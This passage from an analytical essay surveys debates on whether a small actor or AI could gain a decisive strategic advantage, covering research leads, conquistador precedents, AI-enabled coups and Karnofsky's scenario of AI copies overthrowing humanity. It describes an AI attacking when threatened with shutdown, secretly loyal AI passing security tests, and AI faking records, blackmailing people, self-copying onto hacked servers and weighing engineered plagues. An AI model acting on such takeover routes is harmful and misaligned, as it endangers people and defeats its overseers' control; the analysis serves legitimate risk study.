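They also disagreed about computing power. Kokotajlo had suggested that if computers mattered more than ideas, the project with the most computers might pull ahead. Christiano replied that if computing power is what lets an actor take over the world, a large part of the world's spending will go to it. He concluded that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already be a large part of the world economy, and that we should think of it as a coalition of states. Kokotajlo had meant only that the project would have more than any other single project. Christiano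 thought this could be enough only if investors had badly undervalued being the largest project, the same kind of mistake as in the comment on Grace's guide.

I think Christiano's argument is stronger, even though investors make mistakes. The argument about hoarding works best when AI is not yet worth much to customers, while the argument that a short lead is decisive works only when AI is speeding up everything, so a small company would have to get through the period in between without selling much.

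Christiano was much less skeptical about countries. He thought a major power might well pull ahead in technology until it could win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo was surprised that they agreed so much, and replied that the difference between countries and companies might matter less than it seemed, since a company could gain control of a government.

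### Selling services, or taxing those who do

Wei Dai, a computer engineer in the same discussion, also doubted that a company could live on investors' money for long. If AI made the economy grow that fast, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into AI research, and not even Google could match that spending without making money in the short term. But he thought a company could make money without giving its secrets away. Google, for example, sells the use of its search engine, and people can't learn how the engine works by using it.

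*Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes a "search engine" model, in which a company pays for its research by selling AI services and keeps the underlying technology secret. The company might eventually get far enough ahead to win an open war against the rest of the world. It might also do so much of the world's thinking for its customers that it could suddenly redirect a large part of that thinking to its own purposes.

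The company could make its monopoly harder to break by promising that all the firms that hired its AI as their chief executive would cooperate with one another on fair terms. Each firm that joined would make the offer more attractive to the next.

Wei Dai's idea is a much better answer to Christiano than investors' patience, and the leading AI companies now do something close to it by selling access to their models without publishing how they trained them. But this also makes their customers more productive, and some of those customers may be competitors. The plan to take over the customers' thinking also depends on customers not noticing in time and not spreading their work across several suppliers.

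Wei Dai then considered a world with many specialized AI services instead of one general AI. If most of the others relied on one basic service, whoever could alter that service might be able to take over the rest. There might be several such basic services, so several actors might have the means to take over the world at the same time. This fits badly with the idea of a single unstoppable leader, because the outcome would depend on who moved first.

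Kokotajlo thought of a different way to fund a secret project. A government could let its AI companies trade freely, tax the whole economy and spend the revenue on the project, which would use everyone's published discoveries and hoard its own. The project need not fall behind the companies that traded, because its budget would grow with theirs.

This solves the funding problem, but only for an actor that can already tax a large economy. It makes a DSA more likely for an incumbent, meaning an actor that holds a large share of the world's resources before AI adds to it, but doesn't help a small company or an AI that starts with nothing.

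### The mistake about leads

Kokotajlo gave up the argument because of a mistake that none of the critics had noticed. Kokotajlo found it while preparing a better version and explained it in the 2021 review. A lead can be measured in time or in ideas. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The idea lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. Kokotajlo had shown that hoarding could make the idea lead grow, and the mistake was to assume that the clock-time lead would then at least stay the same.

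To see why it might not, suppose the world used to produce 10 useful ideas a year. A 30-year lead was then worth 300 ideas, and a 3-year lead was worth 30. Now progress speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year. According to Kokotajlo's second premise, a 3-year lead is now decisive. But a 3-year lead at the new speed is 300 ideas, and a leader who was 3 years ahead before the speedup is only 30 ideas ahead.

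If both sides hoard all their ideas, the leader gets the other 270 ideas automatically. Each side's own ideas speed it up, so the follower speeds up only when it has the same ideas, 3 years later. By the time both are producing 100 ideas a year, the leader is 300 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars entering a highway 3 seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always 3 seconds behind the first. Bostrom's two cyclists on the hill draw apart for the same reason.

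Usually, however, most of the ideas a project uses come from outside. Suppose 90 of the leader's 100 new ideas each year are public and it discovers only 10 itself. The follower gets the same 90, so even if it discovers nothing itself, it falls behind by only 10 ideas a year. At the start of the faster period the leader is still 30 ideas ahead, but the follower can pick up 30 ideas in four months. The lead has shrunk from three years to four months, although nobody has leaked anything and the leader has as many secrets as before. In Kokotajlo's comparison, a strong wind now provides most of the push on both cars, so the second speeds up almost as soon as the first.

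When progress is only 10 times faster, the leader needs a lead of three years, so four months is far too short. Growing the lead from 30 ideas to 300 would also take 27 years at 10 ideas a year, and the takeoff will probably be over by then.

Kokotajlo concluded that, for a project that produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been during the 20th century, which nobody managed. Lobbying for regulations that keep competitors out, attracting the best researchers and investors, or collecting more data as more people use its product might help the leader, but these advantages would have to be very strong.

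### How much of the argument survives

Kokotajlo still accepts that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff, and that such leads are fairly common today. But he no longer thinks it follows that a project with such a lead could probably keep it. When a reader objected that the essay's main claim was still true, Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff *can* lead to a DSA, but thought the argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely the takeoff is distributed, the more the leader's advantage shrinks by itself.

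Another reader asked whether the correction mattered, since winning a war presumably depends on how many things you can do that your enemy can't, not on how many months the enemy would need to catch up. Kokotajlo admitted that the model was "a bit janky" here and that it might be better to tie a DSA to the idea lead. This makes no difference in the example above, where the leader has 30 of the 300 ideas it needs, or a tenth, and a clock-time lead of four months, or about a ninth of three years.

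The speed of progress does matter over a longer period. If a DSA always takes about 300 ideas, the outcome depends on how quickly the leader adds to its hoard. At 100 times the old speed, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year. A project that discovers a tenth of them itself gains 100 ideas a year on a follower that discovers nothing, so it could go from 30 ideas ahead to 300 in 2.7 years instead of 27, despite starting with a lead of only 12 days. These assumptions favor the leader, because real followers make discoveries too and real secrets get out. But the calculation suggests that a very fast "gradual" takeoff could still produce a winner if it lasted a few years.

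Kokotajlo thought a DSA was also likely if research was very unevenly distributed. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. With the same numbers, and all 30% kept secret, the company would need 9 years to build a 300-idea lead if progress were 10 times faster, and about 11 months if it were 100 times faster. So 30% looks like enough near the top of Christiano's range and doubtful near the bottom.

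A company doing 30% of the world's relevant research would not be small in the sense that matters here, even if it had few employees. If Christiano is right that progress depends mostly on computers, energy and data, the company would already need a large fraction of those. The corrected argument is therefore much weaker support for the idea that a small project could win than the original was. A small project can start with a lead, but a lead based on a few secrets loses most of its value when everybody else speeds up.

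The leader might still benefit if its ideas leak slowly. One reader suggested that technology might speed up much more than the social side of spying, such as recruiting people and gaining their trust, which would make it easier to hoard many ideas than in earlier periods of rapid growth. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor and said a DSA was probably more likely this time than in the past. He wasn't sure, though, that this factor would make up for the automatic shrinking of leads.

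Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, asked whether the country leading in AI could come to dominate the world economically without attacking anyone. In the comments that year, Kokotajlo returned to the question of leaks. He argued that if one country's progress were 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years. Foreign engineers would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Human spies would also have nobody to recruit once AI systems did all the secret work.

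Davidson asked why AI should speed up copying any less than inventing, since somebody who copies a product starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had been thinking of a country where humans did the copying, while Davidson was thinking of one with its own advanced AI. Kokotajlo agreed that a country with equally good AI might copy almost 100 times faster too. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that companies revealed more by selling products and publishing than spies stole.

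They still disagreed about followers whose AI was six months behind. Davidson estimated that in a very rapid takeoff, six months might mean a millionfold difference in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computers. Davidson compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. A follower might well copy too slowly to keep up, though Davidson expected it to have a chance to catch up if AI progress then slowed while factories and robots still took years to build. The followers in this example have lost most of their ability to respond, so it's closer to Bostrom's fast takeoff than to the distributed one that Kokotajlo began with in 2019.

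Counting ideas could also mislead us because progress might come in bursts. The reader who had defended the essay's main claim observed that ideas in any one field tend to get harder to find, and that different projects work on different things. A project that starts on a new field might therefore make the easy discoveries quickly. The reader distinguished a "broad" DSA, an advantage across many abilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in one very important ability. A project with a tall advantage might be extremely dangerous even if it were behind on most things.

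### An advantage in one crucial ability

Sotala had made a similar argument in 2016, without relying on a general lead in technology. Sotala thought the question of whether takeoff is hard or soft was too narrow, and that we should ask which abilities an AI needs in order to take over and how good it has to be at each compared with people. Strictly, an AI needs only a means of attack that people can't defend against and the ability to look after itself afterwards. Writers concentrated on the hard takeoff because an AI that was vastly better than humans at everything would obviously have both.

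Attacking may be much easier than defending. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says attackers usually benefit from new technology first because they adapt faster than the police and don't have to worry about bureaucracy, laws or ethics. Defenders also have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Sotala's main example is disease. Containing one plague can cost millions of dollars, and an attacker that kept releasing new variants would force defenders to develop and distribute one vaccine after another.

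If this is right, a small advantage in something like biological warfare could be enough for a DSA. It wouldn't matter very much whether a self-improving AI soon ran into diminishing returns, or how far intelligence could go beyond the human level. Sotala points out that ordinary economic growth has never produced anything like a hard takeoff, but it has often given one attacker a temporary advantage over others.

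A weapon's usefulness also depends on whether it hurts its user. Countries mostly avoid engineered diseases because a disease can spread back to the country that released it. An AI has no body to infect, so it could use such diseases more freely. But if the AI still depended on the human economy, a plague that stopped the economy would hurt it too. The better it could damage its opponents' resources without damaging its own, the more willing it would be to attack.

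An AI that expected people to destroy it soon might attack even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild afterwards, because it might prefer a poor chance of survival to none. Threatening such an AI could therefore provoke the attack the threat was meant to prevent.

Sotala's argument depends on how badly defenders do, not on the attacker producing a large part of the world's research or keeping a lead for years. It therefore avoids both the 2021 correction and Christiano's objection about money, so it is more relevant than Kokotajlo's to an actor that starts with almost nothing. Schneier, in the same passage, says that society has mostly won so far because attackers couldn't do enough damage to destroy it, and leaves open whether this will last as technology improves. In a gradual takeoff, defenders would also have AI, which they could use to detect outbreaks and design vaccines.

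The attacker would also have to keep its own infrastructure running with little human help, which would have been hard in 2016. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on the essay, expected this to get easier, because as people automate more of their infrastructure, an AI will need less human help to run it and will have more ways to attack it.

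## Historical cases of small forces taking over large societies

Sotala's attacker needs one ability that people can't defend against. Kokotajlo (2020) thought some real conquerors had succeeded with less. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three Spanish and Portuguese commanders who took control of large parts of the world in the early 1500s, each with about a thousand European soldiers or fewer. Kokotajlo was arguing against a view he had heard from Grace, Christiano and others, that nobody can take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined.

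### The three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. (A textbook quoted by the American Historical Association gives the number of men as 450.) He meant to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people and a capital, Tenochtitlan, of more than 200,000. On the way to Tenochtitlan, he recruited allies who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let Cortés into the city. Cortés then took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him.

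The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, beat the new arrivals in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. By then the people of the capital were turning against the Spaniards. In Kokotajlo's account, the Spaniards murdered the emperor and fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They took refuge in the city of Tlaxcala and started a general uprising, while smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The conquest took a little over two years.

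In 1532, Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. An epidemic and a civil war had just devastated it. Atahualpa, the emperor who had won the war, agreed to meet Pizarro, who claimed to come in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor's retinue with gunfire and captured him. The Inca army held back, perhaps for fear of getting him killed. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. Pizarro then killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, in alliance with some of the Inca generals. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, later escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

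In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade, and shut everyone else out. According to Kokotajlo, he had done so by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he got more help from home than Cortés or Pizarro. Like them, he found allies in local conflicts, but he took ports by assault instead of capturing an emperor, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. His ships, armor and cannons were somewhat better than his enemies', though in several battles they had more guns and powder.

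### Weapons and experience

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors needed better technology but that it can't fully explain their success. The Aztecs and Incas had never seen steel armor, horses or gunpowder, but they could still kill a man in armor, and the Spaniards were often short of powder. In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he added that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Despite their better technology, the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times.

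Historians disagree about which weapon mattered most. Matthew Restall favors the long steel sword. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, objects that he underrates the mounted lancer, whom the defenders could not effectively counter. After reading more history, Kokotajlo also ranked horses first. One reader of his essay cited a military historian who placed Native American military technology thousands of years behind the Old World's. If that is right, "better, but not that much better" badly understates the gap, and an AI would need a much larger lead than that phrase suggests to be in a comparable position.

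Kokotajlo argues that equipment wasn't enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country far better. He guesses that they would have lacked the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast. Pizarro interviewed Cortés beforehand, whereas the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs. The historian Alistair Hennessy, in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, lists similar causes, including military and diplomatic skill, superior technology and divisions among the defenders, but adds disease.

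No AI will have experience taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. Defenders can also learn from other people's disasters. One comment on the essay pointed to Japan, which faced far better-armed Western powers in the 1850s and modernized without losing its independence, perhaps because it already knew something about them. Unlike Atahualpa, whom nobody had warned about Pizarro, people today have discussed AI takeover for decades.

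Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, with a tiny share of the resources, a modest advantage in technology and cunning, and little knowledge of the place it is invading. In the discussion that followed, he said such a force can take over a region 10,000 times its size. That ratio would be equivalent to 500 men against an empire of five million.

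### The armies that did the fighting

Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the Spanish conquests and says that scholars have asked a misleading question for much of the last five centuries: how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. The newer histories examine how Spaniards, Africans and many indigenous peoples came to fight on the same side, each for their own reasons. The Tlaxcalans, for example, joined Cortés because he was useful to them. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, says that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In one of the books Dyck reviews, Stefan Rinke calls the fall of Tenochtitlan the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war.

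Kokotajlo's own numbers support the historians here. In the final assault, Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the attacking army. Depending on which estimates we combine, the attackers were outnumbered nearly four to one or outnumbered the defenders five to two, so they did not win against odds of thousands to one.

Kokotajlo doesn't dispute this. In the talk he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, beat one rival at a time and recruit the losers. It helps to offer people a leader they expect everyone else to accept. An AI might likewise advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of the winners. This is a good answer to the claim that an actor must outproduce the rest of the world, because Cortés conquered with an army he persuaded other people to provide, without outproducing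 anyone.

The ratio of 10,000 to one doesn't show how large an advantage Cortés had, or how large an advantage an AI would need. A reader of the talk compared conquest to an epidemic, arguing that once an invader is strong enough for each victory to supply the means for the next, the size of the final conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. Similarly, the richest people in the world aren't a million times smarter or harder working than average. Kokotajlo agreed, and called his idea of a fixed multiplier "a non-starter".

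If each conquest always provided the resources for the next, somebody would presumably have conquered the world by now, and another reader asked why nobody had. Kokotajlo answered that larger empires have more trouble communicating and keeping their own people loyal. A third participant estimated that the largest premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and then split up within a generation. A DSA requires control of the whole world, so the three conquests provide evidence about the early stages of a takeover but little about the final ones.

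The objection about allies also raises the question of when the Spaniards took control. They left most local rulers in place at first, and Tlaxcala kept a favored status. Kokotajlo had written that the Spaniards betrayed their allies in violation of treaties, but in a later edit to a copy of the AI Impacts essay on a discussion forum, he said he was no longer sure of this. He argued that the slow start makes little difference to the comparison with AI, because the important point is when the people under attack lose any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century. That seems the right test, but it is hard to apply, since Manco Inca nearly drove the Spaniards out several years after Atahualpa's capture.

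### How much disease explains

Barnett made the most serious objection to the American cases, arguing that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in about 1526, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa won. Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. In Mexico, it wrecked the Aztec chain of command.

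Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss would have left the defenders with an enormous advantage, since an empire 10,000 times the size of the invading force would still be 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this misunderstood what an epidemic does. A society that loses nine people in ten also loses the officers, farmers and officials who let the rest act together, so it may barely function. Many survivors are blind or sick, and nobody understands what is killing people.

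According to another participant, Kokotajlo's view implies that a society that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power, while Barnett's implies that it loses 99.9% or more. A loss of 99.9% would turn odds of 10,000 to one into odds of ten to one. Kokotajlo later said that, judging only by their equipment, he would have expected the conquistadors to be able to beat a force about ten times their size. If Barnett is right, then, the population loss and the conquistadors' equipment are enough to explain their victories.

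Kokotajlo has a better reply, based on the order of events in Mexico. Cortés had captured the emperor and ruled through him for several months before smallpox arrived, so he can't have needed an epidemic to get that far. Smallpox also killed many of his allies. Kokotajlo wrote down predictions on these points, then checked them against the nineteenth-century histories of William Prescott. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. However, the Aztecs later threw Cortés out of the city, and he took it back only after smallpox had struck.

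The case that disease explains the conquest is stronger in Peru, where the epidemic struck before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo argued, however, that the worst was over by then, that the death toll at that point was probably closer to half, and that civil wars often happen without an epidemic. He thought the Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans without small bands of adventurers taking over their governments.

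Kokotajlo at first accepted enough of the criticism to limit his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he removed the limit after reading three history books. Prescott's books were an odd choice for testing the criticism, however. Dyck's essay is largely about how historians have been trying to get away from Prescott's picture of a few bold Europeans as the main actors, so Prescott's books were likely to make the conquistadors' own skill look important.

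### Why the Indian Ocean matters

The people around the Indian Ocean were not dying of European diseases, so Afonso's success can't have depended on disease. This is why Kokotajlo's third case is so important to the argument. If a thousand Portuguese could succeed there with a small advantage, perhaps disease helped the Europeans in America but wasn't necessary.

Barnett answered that Afonso mostly took trading ports, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo didn't see why it should matter whether Afonso conquered ports or civilizations, since he kept beating larger forces. Malacca, one of the ports, was a city-state with many more people and soldiers than Afonso had.

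A fleet that holds a port can charge merchants for passing, but it doesn't govern the empires inland. *Myths of military revolution* (2018), by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and above all by deferring to powerful non-Western states. Sharman disputes the theory that war at home had made Europeans unbeatable abroad. Kinkel (2019), reviewing Sharman's later book *Empires of the Weak*, summarizes the theory as saying that guns and new kinds of fortresses forced European rulers to build larger, better-trained armies and the bureaucracies to run them. Sharman points out that the overseas expeditions had neither. StrategyPage, in another review of the book, says that Europeans created notable land empires in this period only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa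 and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds.

None of Kokotajlo's three cases shows a small force coming to rule a large, healthy society. Disease played a part in the two takeovers of whole societies, and the third campaign, which took place without disease, did not take over a large society.

A reader suggested a closer case, the British East India Company's rise to power in India. The company sent Robert Clive to set up a trading post and told him to stay out of local politics. In 1757 he defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after persuading Mir Jafar, the commander of the ruler's army, to change sides with many of his troops. The company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. It did not rely on an epidemic, but the decline of the Mughal Empire and loans from Indian bankers helped. Its rise also took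 decades, which would have given a better-organized opponent time to respond.

### The conquests that failed

Kokotajlo picked his cases because they succeeded. He denied that this was cherry-picking, arguing that three great conquerors from a small corner of Europe within one generation could hardly be a coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there was no long list of similar empires that had repelled the Spaniards. At first he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, but he predicted that there would be others like them and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching.

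Searching for other such conquerors was a reasonable test of whether more existed, but it leaves out people who tried and failed. The cases also aren't independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés.

When an audience member at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. With two successes, that would be a success rate of between one in seven and one in four, but this rate means very little because most of those parties never met an empire to conquer, and the count leaves out Africa and Asia.

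Dyck describes some of the failures. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, tried to take the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534–1535. He led Spaniards and native conscripts across the snowbound Andes, where many froze to death, and then found that Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro had got there first. In Guatemala, Alvarado's Kaqchikel allies rose against the Spaniards twice. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556. Alvarado had much the same weapons, experience and access to allies as Cortés, so those advantages were clearly not always enough.

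European failures elsewhere are harder to interpret. Barnett noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies were no more technologically advanced than the Aztecs. But tropical diseases killed Europeans in Africa and their horses. Kokotajlo replied that if disease kept Europeans out, their failure doesn't show that technology and cunning would have been insufficient without that obstacle.

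A society's political structure may also affect how easily a small force can take it over. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick list centralized indigenous government among the usual explanations for Spanish success. Pizarro could give orders to the Inca Empire by capturing its ruler because one man already ruled it. The Spaniards did less well against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, and people in Brazil and parts of Africa played rival Europeans off against one another. No single ruler governs the world, so Pizarro's method would work better against one country than against all of them at once.

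HistoryNet calls the overthrow of the two American empires an aberration in the history of European expansion. Even an aberration like Cortés's conquest counts against the claim that a small actor can never take over a much larger society. But we can't use the three cases to estimate whether an AI that tried would succeed one time in three or one time in a thousand, because nobody has counted the attempts.

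### A small actor or the edge of a large one

The conquistadors were small actors in that Spain did not fight these wars for them. Restall describes them as free agents whom later writers turned into royal soldiers. They were also divided. Cortés fought the governor's men, Pizarro's followers fought a civil war, and Afonso took Malacca against a rival's orders. Kokotajlo found these divisions astonishing and could only suggest that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered.

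But almost everything that made them dangerous came from a large society. Europeans had developed the ships, steel, horses and guns over centuries, and the diseases came from Europe too. Reinforcements helped double the number of Spaniards with Cortés between the landing and the final assault. Kokotajlo concedes that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their audiences with the emperors because they claimed to speak for a powerful king. Afonso was carrying out a royal plan. The Spanish crown ended up ruling Mexico and Peru.

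If we count the conquistadors as a small group, their history suggests that an actor's initial share of resources is a poor guide to how much it can take over, because it can use other people's soldiers. A lone AI or a company would then be more worrying than its own resources imply. But we could also count the conquistadors as an extension of European power. In that case, the conquests mainly show what a technologically advanced civilization can do to one that has had no contact with it, and they are better precedents for an incumbent such as a leading state.

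The second reading fits the facts better, at least in the Americas. Cortés brought the products of one world to another that had developed separately for thousands of years. An AI would also carry the knowledge of a large civilization, but its opponents would belong to the same civilization and could use most of that knowledge too. The Incas started to catch up by capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. People facing a hostile AI would already have computers and probably other AI systems.

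Barnett also expects AI systems to trade and compromise within institutions they inherit from us, so that people keep their property and legal rights even if AI becomes much more capable than they are. When somebody asked how this fitted the history of Africa and the Americas, he replied that colonialism was more like a war between independent societies with different legal systems and little shared history.

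Others in the discussion thought the colonial comparison still applied. Spain could conquer the New World while quarreling with England, and AI systems might likewise compete with one another while taking power from people. One participant imagined a Native American predicting that his tribe would benefit from the laws that kept the peace among European nations. The prediction would have been disastrously wrong, because the Europeans applied those laws mostly to one another.

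Barnett is right that this difference is real, since people would begin as full members of the legal order and the Aztecs never belonged to Spain's. But sharing a legal order didn't protect the governor's men from Cortés. He broke Spanish law by sailing, and the soldiers sent to enforce it ended up in his army. Laws restrain an ambitious actor only while enough armed people are willing to enforce them, and modern coups are closer precedents for someone winning those people over from the inside.

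## How a small group or an AI system could gain control today

A coup usually works by getting enough of the state's army to obey the plotters, or at least to stay in its barracks, rather than by defeating it. The plotters can then use weapons, money and offices that the state built up over decades. Cortés did something similar when he ruled through a captive emperor. An actor that starts out weak might therefore do better to take control of a large organization than to outgrow or outfight it.

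A coup usually fails if too many people refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

### A coup that needs only a few people

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and has to keep enough of them loyal. If AI systems could do all of these jobs, a leader could replace the people with AI that obeyed only the leader.

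A president or general starts with legal authority over many people and machines, but can't count on them to obey an openly illegal order. To stage this kind of coup, the leader would need command of AI systems that would obey such an order. Replacing soldiers with these systems would be hard to hide, so a parliament that saw the danger could forbid it.

The head of an AI company has no authority over soldiers, but might be able to build AI that is secretly loyal to them. A military robot could pass every security test and obey its official commanders for years, then turn against them when its maker ordered it to. A few people in an AI project or a government might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until the group was strong enough to take over.

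Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers make and enforce rules against such misuse, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. A plotter at one company would then face robots made by the others.

This route depends on how much of a state's work AI already does. As long as people drive the trucks, guard the arsenals and repair the robots, they can still refuse to cooperate. But the plotters wouldn't need the whole army to be automated, because a coup often depends on a few units near the capital.

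The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A reader of the report argued that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended, to seize power for itself. The plotters would be relying on the AI to take over the country and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The reader added that if the AI did hand the country over to them, that would at least be evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it follow instructions.

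A coup gives a group control of only one country, so how close it brings the group to a decisive strategic advantage depends on which country it is. Seizing Luxembourg would hardly help, but seizing the United States would give the group control of a large part of the world's computing power and military force. The group could be tiny in either case, so the size of what it could take over is a better guide to how dangerous it is than its starting share of power.

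### A company that a government depends on

A leading AI company starts with money, data centers and some of the best models, but it has no army and can't give orders to anyone outside the company. It could seek influence over a government by lobbying, making donations and hiring former officials. If it had much better AI than anyone else, it could also put thousands of copies of it to work on political strategy.

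The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes how a company could gain power by making a government depend on it. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, governments will increasingly need AI to protect people from AI. They may need it to fix software flaws before attackers find them, to detect fraud that happens too fast for human auditors, and to stop drones that could hunt down anyone anywhere.

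Selling AI gives no company much power while several companies sell AI of about the same quality. But in a fast takeoff, one company might soon have systems far more capable than anyone else's. The police and the armed forces would then have to rely on that company, because no other AI could defend them against its AI. If the AI was loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company might also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

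Governments can normally tax, regulate or nationalize a company because they don't need its help to use force. A government whose forces ran on the company's AI would lose this safeguard.

But dependence wouldn't automatically put the company in charge. If it threatened to switch off the AI that protected the power grid, the government would be in serious trouble, but it would also know who its enemy was and could send soldiers to the data centers. The company would do better to stay on good terms with the government and win one concession after another, or to make sure that the soldiers' own equipment obeyed the company. So if a company did come to rule a country, it would probably do so through years of growing influence or a coup like the ones that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

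A government could protect itself by keeping several AI companies at the same level. Planned Obsolescence points out that this would be hard, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

The government might also be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up people or institutions. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after the equivalent of 20 years of progress at the usual rate.

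### An AI workforce that turns against people

An AI might also seek power for itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on the blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that people build AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He argues that these systems could win through their numbers, even if they were no more intelligent than people.

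One estimate is that human-level AI built around 2036 might take about 10^30 computer operations to train and about 10^14 operations per second to run each copy. The same amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

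The copies could then earn money to buy or rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. If 300 million copies grew tenfold every year, they would outnumber the world's roughly five billion working-age people in about 15 months.

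People could still switch off the servers. To prevent this, the AI would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where it could run computers and factories in safety. It might trick, pay or blackmail people into renting the property, so that on paper everything belonged to a person. It might also stay on its developer's servers and fake the records, so that it seemed to be working for the company. If AI already operated a lot of military equipment, it might instead defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

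From its headquarters, the AI could recruit more people, build robots and develop weapons. The authorities might notice that something was wrong without realizing how serious it was. By the time they realized this, the AI might be able to do so much damage that they would hesitate to attack it, as they would many small countries today.

Running only a few copies of the AI might not be safe either. A single AI could break into enough servers to make some copies of itself, find a few human helpers and earn money through what looked like an ordinary trading firm. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from Shulman, describes a world full of computers that could run such an AI as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

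The AI in this story starts with no property, but by the time it fights, it has grown to the size of a large country, mostly because people found it useful and kept giving it more computers. Karnofsky's argument is therefore compatible with the view that nobody can defeat the world without first becoming about as powerful as the world. The AI is most vulnerable earlier, when it has a headquarters but no army.

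### Would the copies be as useful as they sound?

Computers that can run 300 million AI workers are expensive. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing has been getting cheaper, but a government would probably still pay for much of a project on this scale, or at least guard it closely, which would make it harder for the AI to escape. But a government might also put the project in a fortified site with its own power supply, and an AI that took over the site could use it as a base that is hard to attack or shut down.

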